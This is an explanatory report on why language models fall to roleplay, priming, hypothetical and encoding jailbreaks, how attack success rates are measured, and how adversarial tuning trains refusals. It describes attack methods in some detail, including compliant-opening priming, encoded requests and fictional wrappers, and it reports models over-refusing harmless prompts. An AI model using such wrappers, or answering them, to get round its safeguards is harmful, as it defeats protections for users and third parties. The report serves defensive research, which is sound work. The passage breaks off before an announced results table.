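# Training language models to resist roleplay, priming, hypothetical and encoding jailbreaks

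## What are these jailbreaks, and how is their success measured?

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks change only how the harmful request is presented. The user asks for the same thing inside a story, as a question about the past, after a run of examples in which a model complied, or in encoded text. The plain request is the request stated directly, and the wrapper is the added text or change of form. Developers respond with adversarial tuning, further training on jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses. Researchers judge the result mostly by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The same attack on the same models can score 96% or 3%, depending on how researchers count successes.

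### From predicting text to refusing

During pretraining, a language model learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). At this stage it continues a prompt rather than answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Models learn to refuse requests in later training. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reports that an early version of GPT-4 answered even unsafe prompts helpfully, and that OpenAI had to train later versions to decline them.

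Supervised fine-tuning is one of a few methods used in that later work, called post-training. People or other models write responses to a set of prompts, and training adjusts the model to reproduce them. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format. If the set pairs harmful requests with refusals, the model also learns to refuse.

Preference optimisation trains a model on two responses to the same prompt, making the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. The model can generate both responses itself. For its multilingual safety training, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) had the model answer each harmful prompt several times. When the answers included both a natural refusal and an unsafe completion, the two became a training pair, with the refusal as the preferred response.

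In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model, a second model that learns from human preference labels which answers people favour, as *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. For tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, a program can score the answers.

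Refusal training can happen at any of these stages. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) followed a public recipe that introduces safety examples during supervised fine-tuning and then applies preference optimisation. The original recipe ends with two rounds of reinforcement learning, which add no safety data. The model learns a strong tendency to refuse certain prompts, but it may still fail to refuse on some tries.

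### Four ways to wrap a request

Take a mild case. An employee wants a forged doctor's note to get a day off work, and the model refuses the plain request.

A roleplay jailbreak gives the model a character or scene in which answering seems expected. The employee might cast the model as a clerk in a play whose part includes producing the note. A hypothetical jailbreak presents the request as imagined, fictional, future or historical. The employee might ask how people faked such notes decades ago, or what one would look like in a novel. A priming jailbreak supplies text that makes compliance the likely continuation, such as invented exchanges in which an assistant has already produced similar forgeries, or the opening words of a helpful answer. An encoding jailbreak puts the request into a cipher, a code or altered spelling that the model can still read.

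The employee wants the same document every time and could hand it to the same manager. Each jailbreak changes only the context or form of the request: who seems to be speaking, whether the situation seems real, what text came before, or how the text is encoded. The hypothetical jailbreak fits this description slightly less well, because an account of how people forged notes in 1975 may not help anyone forge one today. Whoever scores the answer has to decide whether it does.

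The styles also overlap. A play combines roleplay with fiction, and a user can encode it too. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used GPT-4 to label the tactics in 16,854 jailbreak prompts from logs of ordinary chatbot use. This yielded about six tactics per prompt and some 5,700 distinct tactics overall. Coarser labelling would have given smaller numbers, but users evidently don't typically write the single-tactic prompts that researchers like to test.

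*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by the mechanism each exploits. Roleplay and fictional framing share one family. Priming is split between two families. Supplying the first words of the answer counts as a conflict between goals, while a long series of compliant examples counts as "data poisoning", although the examples appear only in the conversation and not in the training data. The encoding family also includes paraphrase and translation into languages with little training text. The other three families are persuasion, claims of special privilege, and prompts that overload the model, none of which belong to the four styles covered in this report. The earlier schemes it reviews include one with ten techniques in three families and another with ten patterns in five. Because these categories are conventions, a result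 for "roleplay" in one paper may cover prompts that another paper classifies as fiction.

The same paper tested its scheme by having 48 students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, in two-hour sessions. Attacks succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations. The success rate was 15.1% for conversations that included impersonation or fiction, 9.4% for those with encoding and 6.4% for requests with no technique. Most conversations had several labels and were counted under each, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any one technique.

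In a related but separate kind of attack, a program searches for a string of tokens that makes a model more likely to comply when it is added after the request. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), often produces gibberish. *WildTeaming at Scale* compared the perplexity of GCG prompts with that of prompts built from users' tactics. Perplexity measures how improbable a passage is according to a language model. On one target model, successful GCG prompts averaged about 4,060 and the prompts built from users' tactics about 9. A filter for strange text can therefore catch many optimised suffixes, but it would let a fluent story through. Language models can also write and revise fluent jailbreaks, so automation alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of attack.

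Prompt injection is another related attack. Someone hides a command in a web page or an email, and a model that reads the text for someone else obeys it. The problem is whose instructions the model follows, since the command itself may be harmless, such as an instruction to praise a product. A jailbreak, by contrast, tries to get the model to do something it would otherwise refuse, and the user usually writes it.

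### What goes into an attack success rate

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, define the attacker's task compactly: find a prompt P such that a judge, shown the model's response to P and the harmful goal G, returns "true". The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. To turn this into a rate, researchers choose a set of n requests, apply the wrapper to each, allow up to K attempts per request, and compute

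attack success rate = (requests with at least one success in K attempts) ÷ n

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that the formula for attack success rate, despite the name, counts requests rather than attacks. A request that succeeds in one attempt out of fifty counts as much as one that succeeds every time. Some papers use the term differently and report the share of individual prompts that succeed.

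The requests mostly come from public collections, of which five recur in work on adversarial tuning:

- HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), holds 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image.
- JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, matches 100 harmful behaviours with 100 harmless ones on the same topics.
- StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories and a method for scoring the answers.
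- WildJailbreak, the dataset of *WildTeaming at Scale*, is mainly training material: 262,000 prompts with responses, covering harmful and harmless requests in both plain and jailbreak form, plus separate test prompts.
- XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe, such as a question about killing a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

The harmless prompts test for over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests. Some of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts are written like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful.

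A poor set of test requests makes the measured success rate unreliable, whatever the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 requests that one large evaluation treated as harmful, and found that they included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Models in that evaluation had answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak. Request sets can also be repetitive. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 in AdvBench, an older and widely used set.

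### Why the number of attempts matters

If a wrapped request has a 10% chance of success on each try, the chance that twenty independent tries all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one success is about 88%. In general, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of success on each try. With a 1% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%.

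The figure 392 comes from an earlier study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method, which varies the settings that control randomness in a model's output, and 31% for GCG on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 89% is based on the best of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% is based on a single response. They then sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a very high randomness setting, and the judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. These were the 160 requests that include the dating-app questions, so part of that 83% does not reflect a safety failure.

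Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a cleaner version with 50 AdvBench requests and an ordinary randomness setting. Llama 2 answered none of the plain requests on a single try. After 100 tries each, their strictest judge found at least one harmful answer for half of them, and a rough reading by hand put the figure near 42%. A wrapper that gets many attempts should therefore be compared with the plain request repeated just as often. The number of attempts allowed can also reverse a ranking. In the same paper, a method that keeps rewording the request beat a science-fiction wrapper by 64% to 32% on one model. When each method was allowed at most five responses, and the rewording method was cut from five parallel searches to one, the science-fiction wrapper won by 66% to 16%.

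The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but that chance can differ between requests, and an average hides the difference. If one request in ten always succeeds and the other nine never do, the success rate is 10% after one try and still 10% after twenty. The average single-try rate alone is therefore not enough to calculate the rate for multiple tries. The formula also doesn't account for an attacker who learns from each refusal, whose later tries may well do better than the first.

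### Why the judge matters

The cheapest judge searches the response for stock phrases of refusal and counts a success when it finds none. Others are classifiers trained on labelled responses, or general language models with written scoring instructions. Souly and colleagues built theirs of this last sort, because an answer can avoid refusing and still be useless. Their formula is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

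where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero. So does an answer with nothing specific or convincing in it, and a vague answer rated 0.25 for specificity and 0.5 for convincingness gets 0.375. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes and set this method beside two other judges. The rates below average over three small open models with 50 requests each.

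| Attack | No refusal phrase found | Trained classifier | Model scoring by the StrongREJECT rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into four little-used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Twenty examples of compliance | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first among the attacks under phrase-matching and last under the StrongREJECT rules. A manual reading of the 50 selected answers from Vicuna, one of the models, found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The classifier gave the fiction wrapper no successes, so it is not simply a stricter judge. Nguyen and colleagues did not check their judges against human labels for these responses, so the table shows that the judges disagree but not which column is right.

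Automated judges that assess the content of a response agree with people more often than those that match phrases. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 300 pairs of prompts and responses. Phrase-matching agreed with the majority label 56.0% of the time and wrongly flagged 64.2% of the harmless cases. Llama-3-70B, given written instructions, agreed with the majority label 90.7% of the time, close to the experts' roughly 95% agreement with each other. Souly and colleagues found that phrase-matching overestimated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that its ranking of 17 jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking.

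Errors of this size can hide the effect of a defence. The measured success rate is, on average, the judge's hit rate times the true success rate, plus its false-alarm rate times the true failure rate. With the error rates that Chao and colleagues measured for phrase-matching, an attack that truly succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 67% of the time. If adversarial tuning then cut the true rate to 1%, the measured rate would fall only to about 64%. A judge can also err more on one model's answers than on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted response length could shift a phrase-matching rate by up to 30%, and fixed the length at 512 tokens.

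Even a carefully measured success rate applies only to the model tested. Chang and colleagues gave 150 small models the same safety training and tested each on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Two models that shared a pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98. When only the random seed of pretraining differed, the correlation fell to 0.81. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run and in 27% of pairs that did not. These models had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and nobody has repeated the experiment at commercial scale, where a second pretraining run would be very expensive.

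## Why does a model that refuses a plain request answer a reframed one?

A model that refuses to write a forged doctor's note is still able to write one, since a jailbreak can get it to do so. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave two explanations of why presenting a request differently can be enough, and later research builds on them. Several researchers who have since examined the internal workings of small open models find that, under roleplay, a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Researchers disagree about whether other jailbreaks work the same way.

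### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

A chat model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Most prompts don't bring these aims into conflict, but according to the first explanation, competing objectives, a jailbreak makes refusing conflict with the other two. In a simple example from Wei and colleagues, the user tells the model to open its answer with a cheerful, compliant phrase. That instruction is harmless in itself, and training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. Refusals rarely follow such phrases in its pretraining text, so the model goes on to answer.

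The second explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. For example, a large model can learn to read a standard computer encoding from web text, but its safety training probably contains no harmful requests written that way. Its tendency to refuse therefore doesn't carry over to the encoded request, and the model follows it.

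Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, three leading models at the time. They took 32 harmful requests from the developers' safety testing and presented each in 30 ways, including as a plain request. They labelled every response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They didn't grade the quality of the answers, so the rates below measure whether a model refused, not how much help it gave.

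| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Most successful roleplay prompt from a public website | 75% | 0% |
| Instruction to open with a compliant phrase | 22% | 0% |
| Instruction to open with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules that exclude the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer both encoded | 34% | 38% |
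| Only the request encoded | 9% | 0% |
| Best combination of simple attacks | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks succeeds | 100% | 100% |

The neutral greeting and the reversed rules are controls that keep the length and form of the attack but remove the pressure against refusing. Success on GPT-4 fell sharply with both. Each comparison is rough, because with 32 requests, 22% is seven successes and 6% is two. Wei and colleagues also ran the three best attacks on 317 new requests that GPT-4 and Claude had both refused in plain form. The best attack succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude.

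Results from GPT-3.5 Turbo also support mismatched generalisation. It gave unclear responses to 91% of the encoded requests, apparently because it couldn't read them, and on-topic answers to only 3%. GPT-4 could read the encoding, which made it vulnerable to an attack that mostly failed on the less capable model. Roleplay worked better on the less capable model, where the prompt that succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-4 had succeeded 97% of the time.

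Priming is the clearest case of competing objectives, because it relies on the model's training to continue text. Roleplay is mostly a case of competing objectives too. Wei and colleagues point out that a well-known roleplay prompt gives dense instructions for playing a character and asks for answers that begin with the character's name, so it uses both instruction-following and text continuation. Encoding is the clearest case of mismatched generalisation, but probably not a pure one, because the attack in the table worked far better when the answer was encoded too. Wei and colleagues take this to mean that the opening of the answer helps determine whether the model refuses.

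Hypothetical jailbreaks are harder to classify, and the 2023 tests included no questions about the past or the future. A question about how people forged doctors' notes in 1975 contains no instruction that conflicts with refusing, so mismatched generalisation seems the better explanation. On this explanation, the model has learned to refuse present-tense requests for help but may not extend that refusal to other tenses. A request for a scene in a novel also involves competing objectives, because it adds pressure to stay within the story.

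Attack success rates on encoded requests can also mislead. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that the models it tested scored nearly alike on harmful encoded prompts, and that researchers have rarely tested harmless encoded prompts. Without tests on harmless prompts, a low attack success rate could mean that a model reads the code and recognises the harm, or that it refuses anything in code.

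### Refusal in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made the competing-objectives account more specific by arguing that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time, and one version of Gemma 7B opened with a single phrase 96.7% of the time.

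The researchers then gave base models, which have had no safety training, the first words of a refusal and let them continue. The share of instructions that the Llama 2 base model answered harmfully fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Even a base model usually completes a refusal that has been started for it, so safety training can produce safe behaviour just by making a refusal's first words more likely.

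To see whether training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues had a safety-trained model and its base model read the same harmful answers. At each position they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p_trained(w) × log [p_trained(w) ÷ p_base(w)]

The sum runs over every possible next token w, and D is zero where the two models predict the same thing. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later, so safety training had changed the models' predictions much less once the answer was under way.

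Ordinary training data does little to teach a model more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example refusals don't start a harmful answer and stop halfway. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that training could penalise.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Supervised fine-tuning minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. This pushes up the token's score in proportion to 1 − p. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95, while a later word already at 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01. Once a refusal has begun, the base model predicts the rest fairly well, so most of the learning happens at the start. The paper proves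 a version of this for the idealised case in which later tokens are almost certain. In the two Llama base models it measured, the probabilities rose steeply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5, so in practice this is only a tendency.

If this account is right, priming should be especially effective when it supplies the start of the answer, because the model then begins beyond the point where safety training changed it most. Qi and colleagues found that as they supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the success rate on safety-trained models rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. A series of compliant examples works less directly, presumably by making a compliant opening more likely. The account also helps explain why repeating a plain request sometimes works, since one of many randomly sampled answers may start with something other than a refusal.

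Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, used a priming jailbreak to look for the conflict in the attention heads of two models of about 7 billion parameters. Attention heads are small components that carry information from one token to another. Disabling some heads, which they called safety heads, made the jailbreak succeed more often. Disabling others, which they called continuation heads, made it succeed less often. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the jailbreak succeeded on 16.0% of AdvBench requests. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five lowered this to 4.4%, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. This is direct evidence of competing objectives for one kind of priming. Deng and colleagues did not test roleplay, and they cut answers off after 32 tokens.

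*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer. It found that a model's internal state at the first token of that thinking already strongly predicts whether it will refuse, which suggests that the rest of the thinking often doesn't correct a bad start. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a small set of attention heads in these models that suppress refusal, and disabling them raised refusal rates.

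The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence for shallow refusal comes from particular models and settings. This evidence doesn't show that safety training changes only the style of answers. Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is only part of the problem, because a model tends to continue harmful text wherever it appears in the answer.

### Recognising harm without refusing

As a language model reads a prompt, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Researchers can subtract the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and treat the difference as a direction that represents harmfulness. They can then measure how strongly a new prompt's hidden state points in that direction. They can also add the direction to a hidden state, or remove it, to test whether it affects the model's behavior.

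*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found two such directions at different token positions. Hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it. Hidden states at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, grouped by whether the model would refuse. Zhao and colleagues then asked models whether harmless requests could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at no. Some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong.

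Chowdhury, Chang and Li examined this separation for roleplay in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (August 2026), using Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. They wrote four roleplay wrappers with professional or scholarly settings, and paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. Without a wrapper, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. The wrappers reduced this to between 0% and 10.4%.

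To see what had changed, they took the average difference between harmful and harmless hidden states without the wrapper, r, and the same difference with the wrapper, d. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

retained signal = (d · r) ÷ (r · r)

A score of 1 means the wrapper left the original signal at full strength, and 0 means the signal is gone. When the wrapper overcame a refusal, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens just before the answer. When the model still refused, the score just before the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. The high score at the request is limited evidence, because the harmful and harmless requests contain different words and some difference would survive any wrapper. The scores just before the answer are more informative, because they were lower when refusal failed.

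Chowdhury and colleagues then edited the hidden states to test cause and effect. Restoring the lost difference just before the answer brought refusal back, and in the best settings it did so for every request. However, they built and tested this correction on the same requests. A later experiment on Llama used separate test requests and replaced the outputs of three attention heads with those the model produces when the wrapper lacks its scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6).

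Such edits can also make a model refuse harmless requests. A related edit raised refusal of these by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma, so it didn't restore selective refusal of harmful requests. Another weakness of the main comparison is that, for every model except Gemma, the researchers dropped a standard system message when they added the wrapper. Gemma still showed the same pattern, with scores of about 0.80 at the request and 0.11 before the answer.

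The experiment also separated the effects of the wrapper's parts. When a scenario also included instructions about the task and the form of the answer, harmful answers rose by 53.7 points on average across all four models. Adding a persona as well raised them by a further 12.4 points. The persona seems to matter less than the instructions that come with it, which fits the competing-objectives explanation.

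### Do all jailbreaks work the same way?

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found evidence that different types of jailbreak share a mechanism. They tested seven models on 26 types of jailbreak combined with 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked, they calculated the average change it caused in the hidden state at the end of the instruction. They then subtracted that change while the model answered previously successful jailbreaks of the same and other types. In the four models easiest to jailbreak, average success fell from 100% to between 0.1% and 4.5%. Subtracting a random change of the same size left average success between 57% and 71%.

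Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make a request look less harmful to the model. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks did weaken the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction, but the size of the drop didn't correspond to the success rate. One roleplay prompt succeeded about 96% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B even though the drop was fairly small. The team also removed the harmfulness component from each calculated change and repeated the test. Between 30% and 48% of jailbreaks still worked in three of the four models, and 7% in the fourth. Weaker recognition of harm seems to explain only part of what the jailbreaks share.

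Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They built 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and ran them on five open models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt and predict whether the attempt will succeed. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. On methods included in their training, the probes' accuracy was over 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. When the researchers left one method out of training at a time, average accuracy on that method fell to between 41% and 64% for four of the models, but stayed between 74% and 79% for Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training.

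A linear probe takes a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so it measures the state along a single direction. A non-linear probe can also detect combinations, such as one feature that matters only when another is present. Both predicted jailbreak success about equally well, but the non-linear probe had a larger effect when Kirch and colleagues used each to alter the models' hidden states. The unaltered models complied with 21.0% of a separate set of plain harmful requests. Changes guided by a simple non-linear probe could raise this to 41.0% or lower it to 4.8%, while those guided by a linear probe could raise it only to 27.8% or lower it only to 15.2%. This suggests that a single direction misses part of what makes a jailbreak succeed.

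The two results conflict less than they appear to. Ball and colleagues showed that one correction can restore refusal after many different attacks, which is possible even if the attacks start differently, as long as they all eventually affect refusal. Kirch and colleagues showed that the signs of success present before the answer begins differ between attacks. A probe may also do well on known methods partly by learning which ones usually work, which wouldn't help with a new method. Kirch and colleagues also say that there may be universal features their probes can't detect. The samples differ too, since Ball and colleagues left out the two main encoding attacks from the 2023 tests.

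*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this reading. It compared three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and found similar patterns in Qwen2.5 7B. A roleplay prompt suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, automated rewording did the reverse, and hiding the request in computer code suppressed both. Once the model was writing its answer, the harmfulness signal returned strongly for roleplay and rewording and more weakly for code. The rewording result is hard for any simple account to explain, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active.

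The studies also measure the harm signal at different points in the prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues found a strong signal at the words of the request, while Ball and colleagues found a weakened one at the end of the instruction, which can come after much of the wrapper. In most models, Ball and colleagues saw a smaller drop when they defined harmfulness by averaging over the whole instruction. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about where in the prompt the signal fades. The attacks seem to disturb different early steps and often lead to the same failure to refuse, but nobody has yet tested all four styles with one method on the same models.

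### What the explanations predict about training on examples

If mismatched generalisation is the cause, training on encoded requests paired with refusals should close the gap for that encoding, but perhaps not for another. New gaps also appear as models improve. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 gave unclear responses to 62% of requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher, and Wei and colleagues thought a later model might read it reliably. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

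Competing objectives make a complete fix less likely. Training examples can teach a model to prioritize refusal over other instructions in a certain kind of prompt, but the model still has to follow instructions and continue text. Wei and colleagues therefore doubted that more data or larger models would remove the conflict.

Results from Claude v1.3 gave an early indication of what targeted training might do. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful roleplay. Of the four popular roleplay prompts they tested, three failed on every harmful request and the fourth succeeded on 9%. But Claude also refused a harmless question placed in the same prompts, so it may have learned to refuse the format as well as the harmful content. Some other attack also worked on each of the 32 harmful requests.

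If refusal depends on the first words of an answer, training on ordinary refusals should make the model more likely to open with a refusal but teach it little about what to do later in the answer. Protecting the model when an attacker supplies the opening would then require training examples in which the refusal begins late.

The internal studies differ most over whether protection should spread. If jailbreaks share a mechanism that training can change, training on roleplay examples should also make other styles less successful, but if each attack depends on its own features, the benefit should be limited mostly to attacks similar to the training examples. Some styles may also require more learning than others. Under roleplay, the model still represents information about harm, and training has to connect that information to refusal. When an encoding hides the request, training may first have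 to teach the model to recognise the harm. Researchers can test these predictions by leaving one style out of the training data and measuring whether its success rate still falls.

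## How is a model trained on examples of jailbreaks?

The hard part of adversarial tuning is getting enough good jailbreak prompts to train on. In June 2024, *WildTeaming at Scale* drew on tactics that real chatbot users had tried, while *Adversarial Tuning* (Liu, Xu and Liu, 2024) used automated attacks to generate jailbreaks. Researchers have since changed several parts of the method but largely kept the basic procedure.

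### The procedure

1. Collect harmful requests. Developers can take them from a public set or have a language model write them. One might be the request for a forged doctor's note.
2. Wrap them. A person, a program or another model turns each request into one or more jailbreaks, for example by putting the note into a play.
3. Test the jailbreaks. Developers can send them to a model and keep those that get a harmful answer. A cheaper option is to use classifiers that remove prompts which have drifted away from the original request or become harmless.
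4. Attach a safe response to each prompt. For the doctor's note, this might decline to forge anything and suggest asking the manager for a day off.
5. Add ordinary conversations, so that the model keeps its general abilities and doesn't learn to refuse everything.
6. Fine-tune the model on the mixture.
7. Test the model on separate data.

In the last step, "separate" can mean new requests in familiar wrappers or a kind of wrapper held out of training. Testing with new requests shows whether the model has learned more than a list of forbidden topics, but testing whether it can resist a new kind of wrapper requires a held-out one. Both 2024 projects mostly tested new requests in familiar wrappers.

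### The loss

During supervised fine-tuning, the model reads the wrapped prompt x, and the training program checks how much probability the model gives to each token of the safe response y. The loss is the negative log-probability of the whole response:

loss = −log p(y | x) = −Σ log p(next token of y | x and the earlier tokens of y)

The sum is over the tokens of the response, and the logarithm is natural. If the model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.05, that token adds 3.0 to the loss. After training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11.

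Suppose the refusal has ten tokens, and each one after the first already has a probability of 0.9. Those nine tokens add 0.95 to the loss, so the first token accounts for about three-quarters of the starting loss of 3.94. This fits the finding that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins.

### The two-level objective

The loss says how to train on a given jailbreak, but not which jailbreaks to use. Adversarial training, a method that researchers had already used to protect image classifiers, answers this with a search for inputs that break the current model. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, give a general form of the objective for language models. In simplified notation, it is

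minimise over θ: average over x of [ maximum over x̃ in A(x) of P(harmful answer | x̃, θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a plain harmful request, and A(x) for all the wrapped versions of x that an attacker could write. The inner search looks for the version x̃ that is most likely to get a harmful answer. The outer search then adjusts the weights to make that answer less likely.

Suppose A(x) contains three wrappers for the doctor's note, and the model complies with them 5%, 20% and 70% of the time. The inner search picks the third, and training might bring its rate down to 2%. In the next round, the second wrapper is the worst, at 20%, unless the earlier training lowered its rate too. Training on a fixed collection of prompts instead minimises an average over those prompts. A wrapper that appears in one example in a thousand hardly affects that average, even if it works every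 time.

In practice, both levels are approximate. Nobody can try every wrapper, so an attack method finds a harmful prompt but not necessarily the worst one. The outer step usually minimises the refusal loss from the previous section, because a refusal is a convenient stand-in for "no harmful answer".

Liu and colleagues write both levels as minimisations. The inner search minimises −log p(compliant opening | x̃), which makes a compliant opening as likely as possible. The outer step minimises −log p(safe response | x̃).

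Methods differ in how often developers generate new attacks against the updated model. In the full version, they do so in every round. Liu and colleagues used two stages, and the second stage's attacks targeted the model trained in the first. WildTeaming trained its models on a fixed set of prompts instead of searching for new attacks during training. This was much simpler and let the researchers release a dataset for others to use, but the prompts had to cover a wide enough variety of jailbreaks from the start.

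### Jailbreaks built from real users' tactics

*WildTeaming at Scale* drew its variety of jailbreak tactics from chat logs. It began with single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, and kept the prompts that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. It defined 35 tactics through a manual reading of about 200 of these prompts. GPT-4 then used those definitions as a starting point for labelling the rest, which produced roughly 5,700 distinct tactics.

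The researchers labelled samples of 500 prompts from three older public safety training sets in the same way, and found about two tactics per prompt, compared with about six in the users' jailbreaks.

WildJailbreak, the resulting dataset, has four types of example:

| Type | Examples | Where the prompt comes from | Where the response comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 writes direct requests in 13 risk categories | GPT-3.5 refuses, with a warning or a safe alternative where possible |
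| Harmful jailbreak | 82,728 | GPT-4 or Mixtral, an open model, rewrites a plain harmful request using two to seven tactics | The refusal already written for the plain request |
| Plain harmless | 50,050 | GPT-4 writes requests that sound harmful or touch on sensitive subjects | GPT-3.5 answers |
| Jailbreak-shaped harmless | 78,706 | The same rewriting, applied to a plain harmless request | GPT-3.5 answers |

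A plain harmless request might be a question about how to avoid bacteria when preparing raw sushi. A harmless prompt that looks like a jailbreak might combine a question about left-handed people with coded language and an instruction to ignore earlier rules.

Reusing the plain request's refusal helps because GPT-3.5 never has to respond to the harmful jailbreak, which it might not have refused. On WildJailbreak's test prompts, three versions of GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers between 44% and 61% of the time.

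Two filters removed prompts that had drifted off topic or had the wrong level of risk. The classifier that judged risk agreed with human labels on 90% of plain prompts but only 81% of jailbreak-style ones, so the dataset probably pairs some harmless prompts with refusals and some harmful ones with answers.

For the main experiment, the researchers mixed 50,000 examples of each type with about 300,000 ordinary instruction examples. Some of the ordinary responses to harmful requests began with a refusal and then complied anyway, so before mixing, the researchers used keywords to remove every ordinary example that contained a refusal. They then trained the Llama 2 7B base model for two passes over the mixture.

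They also trained versions without some of the four types. The first three columns of results below are attack success rates and the last two are refusal rates for harmless prompts, so lower is better in all five.

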